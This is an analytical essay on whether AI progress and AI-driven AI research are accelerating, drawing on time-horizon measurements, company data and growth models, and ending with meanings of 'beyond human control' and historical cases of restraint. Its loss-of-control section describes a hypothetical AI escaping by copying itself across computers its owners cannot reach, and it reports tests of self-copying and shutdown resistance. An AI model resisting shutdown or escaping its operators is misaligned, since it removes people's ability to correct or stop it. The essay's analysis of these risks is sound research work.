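A four-month doubling time is very fast, but progress is accelerating in percentage terms only if that time keeps shrinking. To test for this, METR's original paper fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to data on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR has also seen no sign of the slowing that would justify a logistic curve. However, these fits end before most of the fast period. The full series shows a steady rate until about 2024 and a faster one since, but the latest measurements are too uncertain to show whether the faster rate is still rising.

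The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar shape. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many tests into this one number. As with an IQ score, the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind it, so ten points low on the scale may not be the same gain in ability as ten points near the top. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The pace has been fairly even since. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year from late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

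Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year to one every 3.7 months, so the index and the time horizon roughly agree. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely on problems with checkable answers, which are the easiest kind for AI companies to train models on. If such problems have become a worse guide to general ability, both measures would be wrong in the same direction.

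The best evidence of continuing acceleration comes from one company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace, but he argues that the internal models rule out that reading.

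There are several reasons for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the likely range for the true speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, and noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A doubling of pace at one leading company is therefore plausible, but the index for the industry as a whole does not yet show one.

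### Test scores and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks leave out much of what makes work hard. The tasks rarely penalise mistakes or require a model to economise on scarce resources, and they never involve other people. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in these ways. In its 2025 study of other fields, such as self-driving and general computer use, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. This suggests that Witkin's objection casts more doubt on the hours on the chart than on its slope.

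Companies have begun to publish figures on real work, which allow a more direct check on progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

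Naam argues that the OpenAI data contradict the exponential charts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that estimates of these task lengths based on the ECI would be 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the charts predict.

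The estimated growth rate depends a good deal on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two pairs of success rates puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail but remained unreliable on short ones. The calculation is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But it would explain how both sides can find support in the same figures. On METR's cleaner tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate.

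How a business can use a model depends on how reliable the model is. A 50% success rate is useful to a programmer who checks each result and keeps the good ones. The discussion around Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the necessary rate at 95% to 99.9% if the output goes straight to a customer. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many very short tasks. If b in the formula is 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

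Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of general ability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### How quickly people put AI to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, built a general argument on this gap in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Benchmarks measure the methods, but the effect on the world depends on adoption, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working. They give the historical example of electricity, where factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The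 large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around many small motors. On this view, AI could double its time horizon every four months for years while its effect on the economy builds up over decades.

Slow adoption is a serious objection to any forecast that goes straight from test scores to upheaval. It also matters for control, because it gives institutions time to react. But adoption is uneven, and AI companies are among the fastest adopters. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, an increase of 105%. OpenAI also asked staff, in two separate questions, how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of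 computing power. AI can affect the pace of AI research at these companies before hospitals or courts reorganise to use it.

Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily mean more output, and the uneven success rates fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. The disagreement is about whether the hard-to-check parts of research will hold back the rest, as factory layouts limited the gains from electric motors.

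### Why forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of AI progress often concern different events. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a test result, the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Her median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

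*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a bolder prediction. In its fast version, as Naam describes it, AI would complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. This was too fast. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, generously estimates that the best current models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, and the group has since revised its forecasts. But the scenario may have underestimated the pace of AI research. Zvi notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, and adds that a naive extrapolation puts AI research without human involvement less than a year away.

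Small differences in method can move the forecast date of a single event by many years. One example is when AI could do a task that would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, reaching that point would take a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and about four years if it doubles every seven. A starting horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, estimated from OpenAI's own tasks, also gives about four years if it doubles every five months. The 80% horizon from the same data starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months, which gives twenty years.

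Naam's 33-fold gap between tests and real work is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, so a low starting point matters less than it seems. The larger disagreement is about whether reliability on real work will keep improving as slowly as it did in 2026, and seven months of data from one company are not enough to settle that.

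## Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself* describes how this came about at Anthropic. Until 2023, the company's staff wrote code and documents as people did at any other technology company. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and since 2025 coding agents have written and edited whole files. This becomes Good's loop of recursive self-improvement when the successors do more of the research themselves.

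A loop in which AI speeds up its own development can be very weak. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers believed they had reached the singularity, which it defined as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve arguably met that definition a year earlier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

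In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Some mean any feedback from AI into its own development, some mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean AI that improves itself with no human help. The argument for runaway progress depends on an intelligence explosion, in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Whether this feedback produces one depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

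### When the loop accelerates

Economists model the loop with an equation that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for growth driven by research. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that matching GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. On that measure A doubled about every nine months. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

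growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly research productivity falls as ideas get harder to find, a decline that Bloom and his colleagues found in other industries. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research labour increases.

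Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. With a new constant c, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty only if r = λ/β is greater than 1, in which case growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

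The table uses λ = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by | 1.07 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |

An r of 1.2 produces an intelligence explosion, but one that starts fairly slowly. The initial speed matters as much as r. If handing research over to AI immediately makes progress ten times faster, then even with an r of 0.8, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, take 20 months. That is much sooner than in the r = 1.2 column, which has no initial jump. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration, but progress can still be very fast for a while before it slows.

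For this reason, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also models the initial speed-up from automating research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which progress cannot pass whatever the value of r.

### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the added effort must have just offset the added difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

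The best-known case for an r above 1 comes from a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation. They assume, without showing, that AI will be able to do all AI research, and ask whether progress would then accelerate. As Davidson and Houlden summarise it, they argue that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible.

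Later estimates are close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, which puts r at about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives 1.07 for a closely related ratio, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. That interval includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates sharply.

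Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving. Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from the part of AI progress that additional computing power does not explain. Since 2024, AI companies have published little about how much computing power they use. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from a 2.5-fold improvement a year for the initial training of large models to a tenfold improvement for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, the low estimate gives an r of 0.8 and the high one gives 2.1.

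The equation may also not apply to an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Such an explosion would multiply research labour many times over within a few years. No industry has been through anything similar, so an r measured in ordinary times might not hold.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If software improvements let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this slows progress depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. This is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, the same concept as in Nordhaus's tests.

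If the elasticity is exactly 1, computing power slows the loop without capping it. Suppose computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, and the effective r is a third of its usual value. According to an automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), r falls by this factor of three, which puts it below 1. An r of about 1 would fall to about 0.3.

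If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, adding labour can speed up research only up to a limit. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which unlimited superintelligent labour makes software progress only about 30 times faster. The example uses an elasticity of 0.83, which sets the limit at 2⁵, or 32, if labour and computing power start with equal weight. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace experiments well enough that the bottleneck matters less and less.

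Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

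The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu changed one assumption. As AI models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, so a company with ten times the computing power might run no more experiments than before. When they measured the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With an elasticity below 1, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

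We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be distorted if it changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

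There are good replies to the bottleneck objection. Better researchers can choose more promising experiments and learn more from small ones. A company could also stop making its models larger for a while. As its software improved, training a model of the same ability would take less computing power, so the company could run more experiments on the same chips.

The ceiling of 30 also looks doubtful when applied to the past. The formula treats labour and computing power alike, so it implies that unlimited computing power could make a fixed team of researchers only about 30 times faster, even if the team started with an abacus. The formula may work for modest changes to today's mix of people and chips but be useless for very large ones. The replies make the ceiling less certain, but they do not show that labour can replace experiments on the scale an explosion requires.

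### Slow steps

Some parts of research may stay slow even when AI does the rest. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of the work 100-fold, the remaining 10% keeps its old pace, and each step has to wait for the one before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 10.9 days, 10 of them spent on the slow part. That is about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than ten times faster.

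The slow part does not have to stay the same size. If AI takes over all but 1% of the work, the same 100-fold speed-up makes the project 50 times faster. People can also move from the tasks that AI has taken over to the ones it cannot do. Tadepalli includes this in his model, where the most that research output can reach is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling depends heavily on σ. When σ is zero, the ceiling is ten times the output of the human researchers alone, as in the project above. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it is about 370 times.

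Software also has internal bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Automated research could then produce a burst of progress that ends once AI has made the easy improvements.

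The time each round of the loop takes sets a further limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if the first round takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, perhaps because developers must train and test each new model, the rounds stop getting shorter after about eight.

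Progress after that point might still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger gain than the last. Ord argues that recent economic models have neglected this kind of growth, which keeps speeding up without reaching infinity. A minimum time per round therefore rules out the mathematical singularity, but progress could still be too fast for people to follow.

### Chips, energy and data

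The simple model assumes a fixed number of chips, but AI software has only ever improved while the number of chips was growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. They also discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. If some improvements help only at larger scale, software progress could stall once companies stop adding chips, no matter how many automated researchers they run.

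The historical pattern may, however, reflect the companies' choices. Developers expected more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at the current scale. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because companies have had little reason to search for them.

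More computing power needs money, electricity and places to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this wider loop already operates at individual companies. It could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone is too weak to do so, but it is slower because companies have to buy the chips and build the data centres.

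Data could also become scarce. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms has come from better training data, and filtering out bad data may be an improvement that developers can make only once. AI may be able to help by designing practice tasks for training newer models. METR's note concludes that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

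### What AI companies have measured

Company figures show that AI's role in AI research is growing quickly, but they are less informative about how much the research has sped up.

Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an agent may write longer programs than a person would, and eight times as much code does not necessarily make a company's models improve eight times as fast.

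Anthropic also compared Claude with its human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is closer to the skill AI would need to speed up its own development, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks people expected to keep. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than running all of it.

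Another approach is to ask people how much faster AI makes them. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies the model, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. Technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that AI tools made experienced software developers less productive. The models have improved a lot since then, but we cannot tell from self-reports how much the true gain has grown.

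OpenAI's spending indicates how much it values AI labour. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison's best guess is that the sharp rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

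These figures are large, but they measure the inputs to research rather than its results. A company might use 100 times as many agents because each has become more useful, or because the first few were cheap and managers wanted to experiment. OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' own tasks are more informative, and in October they were still low for long ones.

Tests of research ability show similarly uneven results. Models generally beat people at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. They do poorly at finding the cause of complicated bugs. Optimisation suits AI because a computer can score every attempt, but optimisation is also the area where developers are most likely to run out of easy improvements.

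A faster overall pace, such as the near-doubling that METR reported at Anthropic, would be more direct evidence. But progress can also speed up because a company has more chips, more staff or better data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI development with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the feedback is stronger, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. The paper shows that this can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can happen without it. The current pace is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the feedback can sustain itself.

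### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With an r of 1, progress accelerates if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which means an increase of more than about 15% per point.

They then estimate how much AI has raised research productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. If that figure is correct, research productivity rose by about 9% per point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. For that, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

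The true figure could be lower than 9%, because the staff probably overestimated the gain and faster engineers do not add computing power for experiments. But the average combines earlier points with recent ones, which are probably worth more because AI that can run a whole project adds more to research than AI that completes a line of code. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

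The 15% threshold is no more certain than the estimate of r used to calculate it. If software efficiency improves tenfold each year, the highest estimate they list, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%. With the same productivity figures, the loop would already meet that threshold. However, the high estimate may not be compatible with the older figure for research effort, because companies have since begun to use far more AI labour. The calculation suggests that the loop is within about a factor of two of the threshold, either above or below it.

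Tadepalli, of the AI governance research institute GovAI, published a different calculation in October 2026. He objects to models that treat research labour as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency, how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, more copies of the same AI can run, but they eventually have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

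Tadepalli estimated the growth of capability from METR's time horizons and the growth of efficiency from published studies. Each estimate gives a ratio like r, and both ratios must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The capability ratio was 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency ratio was 1.07. He then drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

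The 49% summarizes uncertainty within one model, which leaves out important factors that could raise or lower the figure. The model ignores the computing power needed for experiments and for training, and a shortage for either could stop an explosion. It also assumes that companies add no chips, although they are adding them quickly. The capability estimate depends on time horizons measured on tasks that a program can check. If capability on research that needs judgement grows much more slowly, the shortage of human judgement could become the tighter limit.

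Automation and acceleration are different events, so forecasts of them can differ without contradicting each other. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power, which combines software and chips, would triple by 2029. Newer models may have made the 2025 forecasts out of date. Even if Clark is right about automation, progress could still slow down afterwards if r is below 1 or experiments become the bottleneck.

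An acceleration might also stay within a narrow set of skills. To speed up its own development, AI must be good at improving AI, but it need not be equally good at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics and other work whose results a computer can check. It could spread if the faster research produced advances such as models that learn a new job from a few examples.

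## What "beyond human control" can mean

AI could speed up research in every field without putting technology beyond human control. The phrase "beyond human control" can describe at least four situations.

- Unpredictability: nobody can forecast, even roughly, what a technology will do or lead to.
- The pacing problem: technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, so their decisions come too late.
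- Race dynamics: each company or country could stop developing a technology, but none does, because each expects its rivals to carry on.
- Loss of control: people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems.

Loss of control is the only one of these meanings that requires machines that don't follow instructions, because unpredictability, slow institutions and races can all arise even when machines do exactly what people tell them to.

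### How the four differ

Vinge meant unpredictability when he wrote that people must discard their models of the future, but he did not think it made them powerless. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and argued that people start it and are free to choose its initial conditions. Similarly, doctors who give a new drug to its first volunteers don't know what it will do, but they can lower the dose or stop. Unpredictability comes more from novelty than from speed, although speed shortens the warning a forecast gives. If forecasters can see three doublings ahead, they have six years' warning when a technology doubles every two years, but only one year when it doubles every four months.

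The pacing problem is that the law changes more slowly than technology. It can arise even when everything is predictable and nobody is racing. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter by the American legal scholar Gary Marchant, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful rules. One obsolete rule was a 1958 US law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later learned that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in some animal test at a very high dose, which made the ban too strict, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

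Speed matters most directly here. If a law takes five years to revise and a new generation of a technology appears every two years, the revision arrives two and a half generations late. If one appears every four months, the revision arrives 15 generations late. Some of the delay is avoidable. In 1990 Congress tied clean-air requirements to one ozone standard, although the same law required regulators to review that standard every five years. When regulators replaced the standard in 1997, the requirements stopped making sense. Congress could have avoided this by tying the requirements to whatever standard was current.

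Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War without having the other problems. Both governments knew what a battleship could do, approved the money for each new batch, and had ships that their crews could control. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the British navy, suggested that both countries skip a year of building, but Germany was not interested. Ten years later, the five largest naval powers signed a treaty that largely stopped battleship building for a decade.

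Whether rivals can stop depends on what each of them wants. If each prefers to continue whatever the others do, they will keep a promise to stop only if there are penalties for breaking it. Rivals who would each stop as long as the others did need only a reliable way to check on one another, which was easy with battleships because they could be counted. Faster progress makes a race harder to leave, because a pause of the same length leaves a company further behind. A company that pauses for six months while its rivals continue falls behind by a factor of 1.8 if the technology doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every four.

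Definitions of loss of control differ in how much has to go wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A 2026 definition is more exact, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A model that ignores a shutdown command might meet the European definition, but it would not meet the other two if its operator could cut the power.

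People could lose control of an AI system without a race, a slow government or much technological progress. Suppose a system copies itself onto thousands of computers that the system's owners cannot reach, and keeps sending spam from them. It would be out of control even if everyone could predict what it would do next, the authorities responded the same day, and all AI research had stopped a year earlier. For this to happen, the system must be able to escape control, tend to do so, and have enough access to the outside world. Rapid progress makes this more likely by leaving less time for testing, but a company could also build such a system slowly.

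*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that today's systems sometimes use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios. It treats tests of skills such as self-copying and resisting shutdown as evidence about separate components. Such evidence does not establish that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely.

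### Collingridge's dilemma

Even fast institutions would still have to know what to do. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people cannot predict a technology's social effects while it is new and easy to change. By the time they discover the bad ones, the technology is often so deeply embedded in society that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow. Part of the difficulty is political, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it and resist control, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains.

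*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) calls the dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a parliament that could pass laws overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would know too little to write a good law early on, and a later law would still be expensive to carry out.

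Faster change can make the dilemma worse, depending on what speeds up. Suppose that a technology's harm becomes visible in year 12, that the technology is too entrenched to change by year 20, and that a government needs six years to act. The government finishes in year 18, two years before the deadline. If the harm and the entrenchment come twice as fast, in years 6 and 10, but the government still needs six years, it finishes in year 12, two years too late.

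The outcome is worse if only adoption speeds up. Some harms take a fixed time to appear, such as cancers that develop over decades or effects on how children grow up. If the harm still takes 12 years to show and entrenchment takes only 10, the technology is entrenched before anyone has seen a problem. Better monitoring can help. If it reveals the harm in year 3, the government finishes responding in year 9, a year before the technology is entrenched.

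Faster change can also make a technology easier to correct. Collingridge lists competition, long lead times and large scale among the causes of inflexibility. A power station lasts for decades, whereas companies replace an AI model within months, so they can fix a fault in the next version. The way people reorganise their work around the technology lasts longer. Collingridge therefore recommends making decisions that people can reverse, instead of trying to predict better.

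Collingridge's account gives ignorance a large role, but ignorance does not explain every case. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. People knew enough to act early, but those who profited from lead had more influence than those who warned against it. Genus and Stirling consider such questions when they review his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, including who is accountable for innovation and how far the public takes part.

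### Does technology follow its own course?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, that people have no real choice about technology, which would make reversible decisions of little use. In his view, modern societies adopt the most efficient method in every field, so people who believe they are choosing are only confirming a result already determined by efficiency. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He worried that people drift into large technical systems without deciding to, then adjust their goals to suit what the systems can do. He did not think that machines had a will of their own.

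In his narrower technological completion conjecture, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Simultaneous inventions give this some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so stopping either man would hardly have delayed the telephone's invention.

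Bostrom's conjecture leaves a lot of room for control, because it does not specify when or in what order technologies will arrive. Getting a vaccine ten years before the weapon it protects against is very different from getting it ten years after, and the conjecture allows both. Without dates, the conjecture is also almost impossible to disprove, since a technology that nobody has built could still be built later.

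*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes two forms of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. Jedlička rejects both as accounts of much of human history. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares an invention to a door that people decide whether to open and then whether to go through.

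Law and public money have shaped technology. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be, and American government spending helped create the internet. France and Germany had access to the same nuclear engineering, but France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

These examples refute the strong form but not the weak one. Germany could give up nuclear power because it had other sources of electricity and doing so did not put it at risk of conquest by a rival. Countries and companies have much less choice when holding back means losing a war or a market. Vinge relied on this when he called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness. But rivals can sometimes agree to limit themselves, as the naval powers did in 1922. Technology therefore seems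 hardest to control where races between rivals are hardest to stop.

### Four attempts at restraint

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what is called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. The agency began to relax the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

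The scientists controlled the pace of part of the field for about seven months, and how laboratories worked for much longer. They could do so because few laboratories had the skills and most depended on public money. They also acted while change was still easy, before an industry grew up around the technique. Since the dangers turned out to be smaller than they feared, the episode is weaker evidence about what happens when restraint has to last.

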